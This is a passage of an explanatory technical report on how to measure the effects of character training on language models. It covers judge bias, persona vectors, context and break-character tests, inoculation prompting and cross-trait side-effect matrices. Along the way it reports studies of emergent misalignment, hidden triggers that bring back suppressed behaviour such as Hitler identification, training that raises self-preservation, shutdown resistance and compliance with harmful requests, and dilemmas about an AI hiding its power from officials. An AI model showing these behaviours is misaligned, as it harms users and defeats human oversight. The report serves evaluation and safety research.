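Discarding unfinished replies can also bias the measurement. Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen models often ran out of tokens before answering, and in the main experiments Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that the longest deliberations showed somewhat more of the shift, so discarding them may have made the models look better than they were.

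### Reading a trait from inside the model

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find a trait in a model's internal states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. To find humour, a researcher would have the model answer the same questions under instructions to be funny and under instructions to be serious. A judge model then rates the answers so that the researcher can drop any that don't follow the instructions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other answer scored below 50.

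As the model processes each answer, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researcher picks a layer, averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{funny}} - \bar{h}_{\text{serious}}$$

The persona vector v is a direction in the space of activations. To see whether training shifted the trait, the researcher runs the old and new models on the same neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along that direction:

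$$\Delta s = \left(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

There is good evidence that such directions affect behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points to steering experiments in which adding activation along a direction brought out misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. But Δs is not on the humour scale, so we can't tell from a reading of 1.5 whether the assistant is at 60 or 80.

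Kaplan measured the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, using a related method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. At 75% harmful data, the reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to self-interest, had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. Behaviour with reasoning off had also moved 71% as far, but with reasoning on, the answers had hardly changed.

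Such a disagreement may mean that the model has learned the trait but doesn't show it under the tested settings. Kaplan's results support this explanation, because the shift appeared when the reasoning was switched off. The reading may also have moved for an unrelated reason, which is quite common. When Kaplan trained Qwen only on correct medical advice, the power-seeking reading shifted, yet the model did not become less aligned on self-interest. Harmful answers produced a further shift about half that size.

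Nghiem and colleagues found the same weakness when they used internal readings to flag models that had become broadly misaligned. A monitor built on a single persona vector, for "evil", missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Their monitor, which combined seven traits, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

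If the humour reading jumps while the replies stay the same, the developer should test the model in other settings before drawing a conclusion. If jokes appear with reasoning off, the model has learned more humour than the first test showed. If no jokes appear in any setting, the reading may be measuring something else, perhaps a more informal style.

The replies can also become funnier while the internal reading stays flat, since a vector built from dry wit might miss puns. The reading can also level off early. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the internal drift stopped growing within ten training steps, and its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. A flat internal reading is poor evidence that exaggeration has stopped. Because the target describes replies, evaluators have to judge from the replies whether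 the assistant has overshot.

### When a judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge can detect a shift even if it is imperfect and no more capable than the model it scores. As long as the judge's biases are the same before and after training, they cancel in the comparison. If a judge scores every reply ten points too high, correct scores of 62 before training and 66 after become 72 and 76, and the difference is still 4.

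That is correct for a constant number of points, but a judge can be consistent in other ways. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for a judge that makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it decides whether each reply contains a joke. If θ is the true share of replies with jokes, q₁ the chance that the judge recognises a joke and q₀ the chance that it correctly passes over a plain reply, the share it reports will on average be

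$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

The last term cancels in a before-and-after comparison, but the multiplier on θ does not. If the judge's error rates stay constant, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rise from 30% to 50% is measured as a rise from 48% to 60%, which understates the 20-point change by 8 points.

Kaplan's medical results show the same effect. In a check on known answers, the classifier labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. If it were equally accurate on the trained models' answers, the 54% rate of harmful answers reported for Qwen at 100% harmful data, with reasoning off, would be about 70%. Kaplan warns that the reported rates are too low.

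Biases can also fail to cancel because training changes the features that sway the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that irrelevant features of a response, such as length and sentiment, easily influence even strong judge models. For example, if a judge adds one point of humour for every 20 extra words and retraining makes the replies 80 words longer, the score rises from 62 to 66 even if the replies are no funnier. The null test can't detect this because it compares two samples from the same assistant, which have the same average length.

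Something similar may have happened in Kaplan's study. When a model misunderstood the question, the classifier assigned its reply to a category anyway. With reasoning off, Qwen trained on correct advice at first seemed 5 points more aligned than the unmodified model. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, the gain fell to 2.5 points and its interval included zero. The main effects of the harmful data remained after the same check.

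Running the judge again won't reveal such biases. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the noise between repeated scorings by one judge was about a fifteenth of the noise between different judges. Having people score a sample of replies from both the old and the new assistant is more useful. If the judge scores the old replies 3 points too high on average and the new ones 7 points too high, its error accounts for the whole 4-point rise.

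## Tests of whether the trait appears where it does not belong

The target for the humorous assistant includes a humor level of about 5 for conversations where the user is grieving or in danger. Such conversations are rare, so the assistant can miss this level while its overall average is still on target. To check for this, the developer has to write prompts where a joke would be out of place and score the replies separately.

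### Four groups of prompts

A context test needs at least four groups of prompts. The first group invites humour, such as a request for a wedding toast about a friend who is always late. The second is neutral prompts, like the basil question, which neither invite humour nor rule it out. In the third, humour is unwelcome because the user has lost a parent or is asking what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. The fourth is neutral prompts with a request to drop the trait, such as "No jokes, please."

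The developer sets a target for each group before training. Here are hypothetical average scores for the original model and three trained assistants.

| Prompts | Target | Original model | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour invited | 75–85 | 52 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Neutral | 55–65 | 30 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Humour unwelcome | at most 5 | 2 | 4 | 38 | 4 |
| Asked to drop it | at most 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 41 |

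Suppose that 10% of real conversations invite humour, 84% are neutral, and the other two groups make up 3% each. The overall averages are then 59.3 for A, 60.3 for B and 60.4 for C, which are too close to tell the three apart. But B jokes with the bereaved, and C keeps joking after users ask it to stop. The original model did neither, so training caused both faults. B probably needs training examples from sad and urgent conversations, while C probably needs examples of users asking for a plainer manner and getting it.

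The first row tests for the opposite mistake, because an assistant that had lost its sense of humour entirely would score perfectly on the last two rows.

Unwelcome humour also needs its own limit on extreme replies, such as no more than one in a hundred scoring above 20. If none of n independent replies fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Confirming a 1% limit therefore takes about 300 replies without a failure, whereas 30 would only rule out rates above about 10%.

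Paired prompts help to show what the assistant is responding to. One prompt might ask how to keep a basil plant alive, and another might say, "My mother died on Sunday and I've brought her basil plant home. How do I keep it alive?" The gardening question is the same, so a drop in humour from about 60 to about 5 must come from the bereavement. A third version says, "My basil died on Sunday. How do I keep the next one alive?" Humour should stay near 60. If the assistant offers condolences instead, it has learned to react to the word "died" and may well miss a bereavement described in other words.

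Some cases have no obvious answer. If a user jokes about their late father's terrible driving, a completely humourless reply could seem cold. Under the humorous constitution in Open Character Training, which prescribes levity even in serious discussions, something like B's 38 might even be appropriate. It's better to put such prompts in a separate group and decide on a target beforehand than to argue about them after scoring.

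### The break-character tests

Maiya and colleagues tested a version of the fourth group for a different purpose, to find out whether training had changed the assistant's default behaviour or only taught it a role. They compare this to the difference between how an actor behaves onstage and offstage.

They collected each model's answers to 500 prompts that they had not used in training. Then they collected answers to the same prompts eight more times, each time adding a different instruction meant to break the character, such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." To check whether the character persisted, they trained a classifier to pick which of the eleven personas an answer fitted best, using the answers given without added instructions.

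They report the classifier's performance as an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of answers labelled humorous that really came from the humorous model, and recall is the share of the humorous model's answers that received that label. With P for precision and R for recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A score of 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly. A low score suggests the models had gone back to sounding like ordinary assistants.

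Personas created by a system prompt broke easily. Activation steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuned models kept their characters best on average. Among these, models trained with both distillation and introspection did better than those trained with distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model, before any character training, answered a prompt. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. With distillation alone, the F1 scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After introspection, they rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Models without introspection more often returned to the plain manner of the first answer.

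Neither test measures how strong the trait was. The classifier had to choose one of eleven personas and had no category for a plain assistant. If a request for neutrality cut an assistant's humour from 60 to 10, one remaining quip might be enough for the classifier to label it "humorous". The F1 score could stay high even though the user got most of what they asked for. A drop from 95 to 60 might not change the score either.

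### When persistence is a fault

Maiya and colleagues count persistence as depth of character, and there is a good case for that. A developer who trains an assistant to be candid can't rely on that candour if a bland earlier reply or a stray phrase can remove it.

But a user who asks for a neutral answer and gets a pun has a reasonable complaint. To that user, a trait they can't turn down has spread too far, however deep it goes. The F1 scores can't show which description is right, because the character would survive the instruction under either one.

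The eight instructions also mix two different requests. About half ask the model to respond as its real or usual self, as in "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." If character training has worked, a humorous answer follows that instruction. The others ask for a plainer manner, so a joke would violate an instruction such as "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style."

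Scoring responses to the two kinds of instruction separately on the intensity scale would distinguish depth from overshoot. Here are hypothetical results for three assistants that all score 60 with no instruction.

| Assistant | Told to be itself | Told to be neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow role | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Deep but adjustable | 58 | 4 | 31 |
| Deep and stuck | 58 | 52 | 55 |

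The developer wants the middle assistant, but the stuck one gets the highest average. Maiya and colleagues published break-character results averaged over all eight instructions, so their finding that introspection increases persistence could reflect either pattern, or some of both. They have released the models and data, so anyone could rerun the test and score each instruction separately.

Their follow-up test is easier to interpret. A user who says "Tell me more" isn't asking for a plain reply, so on an everyday topic the developer would want the humour to come back. The humour would be worrying only if it also came back in a sombre conversation. The developer could check this by running the test with first answers about a bereavement and seeing whether the next reply stays serious.

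Other tests can show how much control the user has over the trait. The developer can ask for "a bit less" humour as well as for none, and check that the first request has a smaller effect. They can also continue the conversation for ten turns after "No jokes, please" to see whether the jokes return, then ask for one to see whether the assistant can still joke. Asking it to draft a formal letter of complaint would show whether its own manner appears in documents that the user will sign. For all of these tests, the developer needs to compare the results with the original model's scores, since a small model may be bad at following such instructions whatever its character.

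The right result also depends on the trait. A model asked to stop joking should show almost no humour, but a developer would normally want a model to stay honest even when asked not to be.

### Training against prompting

Besides its matrix of effects across traits, *Side Effects of Character Training* includes an experiment that tests training against prompting. The researchers took Qwen 2.5 7B models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned and gave each one all three constitutions in turn as system prompts, producing nine combinations, such as a misaligned model told to be loving. They scored every combination for all three traits with EigenBench, in which language models use a written constitution to compare one another's answers to moral dilemmas.

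They then estimated how much of the variation in the scores came from the training and how much from the prompt. The calculation compares two sums of squares:

$$\text{training share} = \frac{SS_{\text{train}}}{SS_{\text{train}} + SS_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The first sum, SS_train, grows as the three models' average scores move apart, and SS_prompt grows as the three prompts' average scores do. Training accounted for 95.2% of this variation in the loving scores, 71.2% in the sarcasm scores and 42.6% in the misalignment scores.

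The researchers find these results encouraging for safety because the loving model resisted potentially harmful prompts, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's misalignment and sarcasm. But the same resistance might make it hard for a user who finds the loving assistant cloying to tone it down.

The percentages don't support a claim that strong. The prompts described other characters, and none simply asked for a neutral manner or placed the user in a different situation. The percentages also depend on which prompts and models the researchers included, so adding a much stronger prompt could lower the training share even if the models stayed the same.

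The formula also leaves out the interaction, the part of the variation that arises when a prompt affects one model differently from another. This is the most important part of the variation for a context test. Suppose a developer tests a humorous assistant and a solemn one, each with one prompt describing a casual chat and another describing a hospital ward. These are two possible sets of humour scores.

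| | Humorous, casual | Humorous, hospital | Solemn, casual | Solemn, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second set | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the first set, the humorous assistant jokes only in casual chat, as intended. In the second, it jokes on the hospital ward, yet the formula gives a training share of 50% for both sets. Because the trained humour in the first set depends on the setting, a third of all the variation there is interaction, which the formula leaves out. A developer should look at the separate scores before any summary of them.

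### Published rules on tone

Whether users may turn a trait down is partly a question of policy, and OpenAI has published its policy in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, OpenAI described a warm, empathetic and helpful default style and said the document also explained how to adapt it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) called its most flexible defaults "guidelines", which context could override even without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

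A later explanation, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says models should follow a chain of command, which includes applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If everyday humour is a default under this chain of command, a request for a neutral answer should override it, and news of a death might too. Assistant C's 41 and assistant B's 38 would then both be failures.

The current version has less detail to test against. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, the revision of 29 October 2026 added guidance on context and personalization but removed most of the detailed style guidance.

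Anthropic nudges Claude towards traits and explains its reasons, which relies more on judgment than OpenAI's chain of command does. This allows Claude to reply seriously to a grieving user, but an evaluator has to work out from the reasons how serious the reply should be. The chain of command allows simpler tests, such as checking whether a model that jokes by default stops when a user asks it to. With either approach, someone has to turn the policy into target scores for each setting.

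### Confining a trait to its setting

If a trait appears in the wrong places, the simplest fix is probably to change the training pairs. In Open Character Training, the in-character answer is always the preferred one. A developer could reverse this for bereavements and emergencies, so that the plain answer is preferred to the funny one. But this covers only the settings the developer thinks of, and traits can spread beyond their intended settings, as creature words spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

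A newer technique changes the instructions in the training prompts but keeps the answers the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with a system prompt that called for the unwanted trait, then tested them without it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without such a prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

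Their explanation is that the model can already predict Spanish from the instruction, so training does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. The instruction therefore has to describe the trait. When they trained a model to write insecure code, which can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, a prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the wider malice. A prompt that described the model's habit of putting subtle errors in its code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

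For the humorous assistant, a developer could add the instruction "You make jokes even when the user is grieving" to the training conversations in which the teacher jokes about a death. The model might then attribute those jokes to the instruction and stay serious with grieving users when the instruction is absent. But it might also become less funny elsewhere. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, its use of capitals weakened too, although this didn't happen with Qwen. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply more directly to the introspection stage than to DPO.

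The larger problem is that the unwanted trait may remain and reappear under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that can lead them to identify as Hitler. During training, the researchers inoculated them with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so in 90% of answers when the inoculation prompt was restored. Close paraphrases of that prompt also brought the behaviour back.

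Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger a trait. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out malicious answers in a model they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Similarly, an assistant trained to be humorous might start joking when an operator tells it to treat bereaved users with care. Average scores from tests run without a system prompt would not reveal this.

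*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description with an invented token, which users are unlikely to type by accident. On a sports task with Qwen, typing the English label brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with that label, but 0.1% after inoculation with the invented token. On another model, OLMo, the invented token also made the trait the researchers wanted to keep, a habit of adding historical background, less common. It appeared in 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after ordinary inoculation.

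A model trained with an invented token may not learn a sensible boundary. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the token stood for a kind of quarantine, and prompts that placed the model in quarantine raised its rate of misaligned behaviour. But prompts saying it was not in quarantine often did too. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. The model seems to have responded more to the token's presence than to the meaning of the sentence around it.

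*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the leftover cue. After inoculation, the researchers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it would have without the prompt. This method suits a trait that is unwanted in every context. It is harder to apply to humour, because the developer wants some prompts to change the assistant's behaviour. Training the assistant to ignore every cue about humour would also teach it to ignore requests not to joke.

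A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore test prompts close to the boundary as well as ordinary ones. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose them by comparing the model's internal states under a new prompt with its states under the inoculation prompt. The more similar the states were, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity between the prompts' text did. For the assistant inoculated with "You make jokes even when the user is grieving", the developer could rank a few hundred plausible operator prompts by this similarity and test the closest first. The developer should test each one with both a basil question and a message about a death, since an operator's instruction to keep things light may still be in force when a user shares bad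 news.

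## Measurements of traits nobody set out to change

The humorous assistant could average 60 for humour in everyday conversation, stay serious with grieving users and stop joking on request, and still have changed in ways its developer didn't want. It might have become more sarcastic, less candid about bad news, or more willing to help with a harmful request. Each of these would be a collateral shift, a change in a trait that the training did not target, and measuring humour alone would not detect it.

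To find collateral shifts, researchers train a separate model on each of several traits, then measure every trait in every model. The results form a cross-trait matrix. Here is a hypothetical one, showing changes from the original model on a 100-point scale.

| Trait measured | Trained for humour | Trained for warmth | Trained for candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | +30 | +4 | −3 |
| Warmth | +6 | +25 | −12 |
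| Candour | −2 | −15 | +20 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the intended effects, and all other cells show collateral shifts. Each column shows the effects of one kind of training on every trait. Training for warmth, for example, raised warmth by 25 points and lowered candour by 15.

### How EigenBench scores a model

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, includes a matrix like this for Qwen 2.5 7B and the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues released. The scores come from EigenBench, a method that Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) designed for traits like kindness, where reasonable judges can disagree and there is no answer key.

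Two models answer the same scenario without seeing the constitution. A third model, which isn't told which model wrote which answer, comments on how well each answer fits the constitution and then picks one or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.

A statistical model turns these comparisons into a trust matrix T, where T_ij estimates how often judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole group. The final scores t satisfy

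$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

The scores appear on both sides of the equation because each judge's vote is weighted by its own score. Suppose the group has only a funny model and a plain one. When judging, the funny model would pick its own answer 80% of the time, and the plain model would pick the funny answer 60% of the time. A simple average would give the funny model a score of 0.70, but the equation gives it 0.75 because its votes count more than the plain model's.

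EigenBench then converts the scores to Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess:

$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

N is the number of models, so a model with an average score gets 1500. The preprint reports gains over the original Qwen model, and the 1500 and the N cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other. So a gain of G points means the trained model's score is 10^(G/400) times the original's.

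| Trained on | Measured on | Elo gain | Multiple of the original's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 | 4.0 |
| Humour | Humour | +226 | 3.7 |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 | 1.1 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 | 1.9 |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 | 2.2 |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 | 1.3 |

The average intended gain over all eleven traits was 156 points, so the training mostly worked as intended. A multiple of 4.0 means that the judges favoured the model's answers much more often, which even a small but consistent difference could produce. It doesn't mean that the model is four times as sycophantic. Each row of the matrix comes from a separate run with its own scale, so the figures don't show that humour training worked twice as well as misalignment training.

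The flourishing persona's constitution, goodness, calls for candour and concern for humanity. Training on it raised the goodness score by only 15 points, and all ten of the other personas scored below the original model on goodness. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's makers having already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, which left little room to improve and a lot of room to decline. This is plausible, and it means that a small gain on the trait being trained may reflect the starting model more than the training.

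All 200 scenarios in the matrix were moral dilemmas. In one, an AI could hide its growing control of city traffic from officials, and in another, an AI could steal money to keep life-saving medical devices running. The researchers concede that such dilemmas are a poor test of poetic or mathematical traits. The dilemmas also make the +226 for humour harder to interpret. The developer in the running example would want few jokes about failing medical devices, so a large gain in these scenarios could be overshoot in range, even though it is on the diagonal and looks like success.

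### Sarcasm and misalignment

The sarcastic model scored higher on misalignment than the model trained to be misaligned. This is the preprint's most striking result, but the 25-point gap is weak evidence. The error bars show one standard deviation, and a 95% interval would extend about twice as far. If the two scores have equal and independent errors, each standard deviation would have to be below about 9 points for the 95% interval around the gap to exclude zero. The researchers also calculated the bars by resampling individual judgments, which ignores the similarity between judgments of the same scenario. As with the six wordings of one question, this probably makes the bars too short. Each persona also comes from a single training run.

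The 140-point rise over the original model is harder to explain as noise. But it also stood out among 110 off-diagonal cells, and the most extreme of many noisy results tends to overstate the real effect.

What the rise means is less clear. In the traffic scenario, the sarcastic model mocked the idea of hiding one's powers while "becoming an autonomous traffic dictator". Most people would take that as an objection. The judge took it as encouragement to hide the powers. In this example, at least, part of the misalignment score seems to come from a judge that reads irony literally. (Not all of it need be a mistake, since the misalignment constitution also rewards leaving the user confused, and a page of sneering is not much help with a dilemma.)

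EigenBench's weighting makes this worse. Chang and colleagues assume that a model which fits a constitution better is also a better judge of it. They note that this is probably true of kindness but may not be true of plain speaking. For misalignment, it would give the most weight to the most misaligned models. Here the sarcastic model scored highest, so its judgments had the most weight. The preprint acknowledges the problem and suggests weighting all judges equally for constitutions like this one.

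There is some other evidence of a link. The misaligned model was among the highest scorers for sarcasm. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Three larger Qwen models with this problem also scored higher on sarcasm and lower on goodness than the original.

But the link disappeared when the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in a prompt instead of training on it. *Context Awareness* found that it also depends on the model. That study fine-tuned each of the same eleven personas on data that causes emergent misalignment. Sarcasm training made the resulting misalignment much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, but every persona, including the sarcastic one, reduced it on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the preprint's matrix. A developer with a sarcastic assistant has good reason to test it for harmful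 behaviour, but these results don't establish that sarcasm causes misalignment.

### Twenty-four traits and four ways to raise them

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built a larger set of matrices. Instead of peer judging, they used a single judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, to score each response from 0 to 100. They tried to raise 24 traits, including agreeableness and power-seeking, in Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

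They raised each trait in up to four ways: describing it in a system prompt, putting eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers, and training it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

They call a collateral shift "spillover" and define it as the change in trait B after they raise trait A:

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after}) - z_B(\text{before})$$

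$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\text{logit}\left(\frac{s_p + 0.5}{101}\right)$$

Here s_p is the judge's score on test prompt p. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 101 keeps the logit defined for scores of 0 and 100. The constant σ_B is the standard deviation of trait B's logits across the original model and all versions of it altered by the same method. If training moved warmth from 50 to 70 on every prompt and σ_B were 2, the shift would be 0.42.

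In successful runs, off-target traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. Hunter and colleagues divided the average size of each run's off-target shifts by the size of its on-target shift, and the median ratio was 0.27. A run that moved its own trait by 2 units would typically move the other 23 by an average of about half a unit, some up and some down. Because the ratio doesn't account for direction, noise alone would keep it above zero, and an average over 23 traits can hide one large change.

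Fine-tuning on cooperation produced one of the larger changes, raising compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

The study provides less evidence about the traits that character trainers most often want. Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that changed their target trait by less than 0.2. Fine-tuning for agreeableness and for care for the user missed this threshold in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, so the fine-tuning results for those traits come only from the pretrained model.

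### How much change any training causes

A fine-tuned model may become more compliant with harmful requests whatever its training examples are about. To measure this, Hunter and colleagues trained three control copies of each model on data they built the same way but didn't aim at any trait. They also calculated each trait's drift, which is its average shift when they trained for the other traits. The largest effects they highlighted for Qwen3.5-9B follow.

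| Trait measured | Control fine-tunes | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Care for the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

The 0.84 rise in harmful compliance after training for cooperation looks less alarming given that training Qwen for an average trait raised it by 0.56. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't be right, because the first covers three models and the second only one, but much of the 0.84 rise probably has little to do with cooperation. Care for the user fell by 0.52, which is less than Qwen's average fall.

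Drift seems to occur partly because fine-tuning on almost anything new undoes some of the training that turned the pretrained model into an assistant. Across the 24 traits, Qwen's drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the finished assistant and its pretrained version.

The model that writes the training data can also pass on its own traits. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of Qwen3-8B with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for Nemotron. Every persona in Open Character Training was trained on data from GLM 4.5 Air, so some of their collateral shifts may come from GLM rather than the constitution.

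A good control for the humorous assistant would therefore remove only the humorous constitution. The same teacher would answer the same prompts, and the developer would train on those answers for the same number of steps. Anything the humorous model has in common with this control isn't a result of the humour. Kaplan's comparison with a model trained only on correct medical answers follows the same logic.

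### Which traits a model prefers to express

Maiya and colleagues looked for collateral shifts using a much longer list of about 150 single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". A system prompt named two random traits and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. They repeated this 25,000 times and calculated an Elo score for each trait.

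In EigenBench, models compete on one trait. Here, traits compete within one model. The difference between two traits' Elo scores predicts how often the model will choose the higher one:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With a difference d of 100 points, the model would choose the higher trait 64% of the time, and with 400 points, 91%.

After training on the loving constitution, the scores spread out a great deal. Choices that had been close to 50/50 became predictable, which Maiya and colleagues describe as the assistant becoming more "opinionated". The three models also became more alike, and the average rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Before training, Gemma had leaned towards being excitable and even anxious, Qwen towards methodical and formal, and Llama towards colloquial.

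A developer who cares only about lovingness would consider that convergence a success, while one who picked Gemma for its excitability might see it as a loss. GLM was both the teacher and the judge for all three students, so some of the similarity may come from GLM. A control without the constitution would show how much.

A wider spread isn't a measure of overshoot, because choosing "gentle" over "arrogant" every time says nothing about how gently the model then writes.

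### Expected losses and unwanted ones

The loving and flourishing personas both came to prefer arrogance and similar traits less. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution, since it never mentions arrogance. That seems right, but Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise. The evidence is therefore that these particular traits fell.

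An assistant trained to be warmer should also become less cold, because losing an opposite trait is part of gaining the trait itself. Other losses follow from the wording of the constitution. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports that loving training lowered goodness and goodness training lowered lovingness. The loving constitution tells the assistant to avoid harshness, while the goodness constitution says that harsh truths are sometimes necessary. The misaligned Llama persona also scored 13.5 points lower than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its constitution asks for plausible advice that misleads, so the wrong answers were arguably intended.

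Some unplanned changes are improvements. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than ten points under both the flourishing and the loving personas.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that Gemma models trained to be cautious were also markedly more cautious with GPU hours, and somewhat more so with human lives and other people's money. It also reports selective effects on neighbouring preferences. Whether the caution with GPU hours is intended or a side effect depends on how far the developer meant the trait to reach, as written down beforehand.

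The developer of the humorous assistant can settle this by listing the other traits before training, with the change they expect or will accept in each. Here is a hypothetical list with results, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Trait | Accepted change | Control training | Humour training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solemnity | any fall | −1 | −25 |
| Sarcasm | at most +5 | +1 | +18 |
| Candour | within 3 | −6 | −7 |
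| Refusal of harmful requests | no fall beyond 1 | 0 | −6 |

The fall in solemnity and the rise in humour are the same change. Sarcasm and refusals both moved beyond their limits but hardly changed in the control, so the humorous examples are the likely cause, and the developer should check them for mean jokes and jokes that dismiss a danger. Candour also fell beyond its limit, but plain training lowered it almost as much. Adding examples of candid answers might therefore restore it, but making the assistant less funny would not.

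Nobody can list every trait. Hunter and colleagues found that 19 of the traits they studied fell roughly into three clusters, centered on narcissism and power-seeking, care and agreeableness, and honesty and cooperation. Measuring a few traits from each cluster would cover many traits with few tests. But self-preservation belonged to none of the clusters, and training for harmless traits raised it more often than any other worrying trait, so traits that matter for safety need their own tests.

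### Predicting side effects before training

Predicting side effects by reading the training data would take less work than measuring them after training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models can make such predictions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They ran an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, and kept 6,575 of them. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress. A model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies, which a developer could easily mistake for an exaggerated form of a remorseful character.

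Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read examples from some of these datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and the best model, a version of GPT-5.6, was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets cause several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

The 86% is less impressive than it looks. The model named the search's target behaviour in 57% of cases. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the test caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score.

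The search also selected datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict. The effects of ordinary character-training data should be easier to predict, but can still be hard. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a business-skills dataset had made the model more dishonest.

Trial runs seem to forecast the collateral shifts from fine-tuning better than reading does. Hunter and colleagues compared several forecasting methods by the rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts.

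| Forecast based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt describing the trait | 0.58 |
| Average drift in the same model | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
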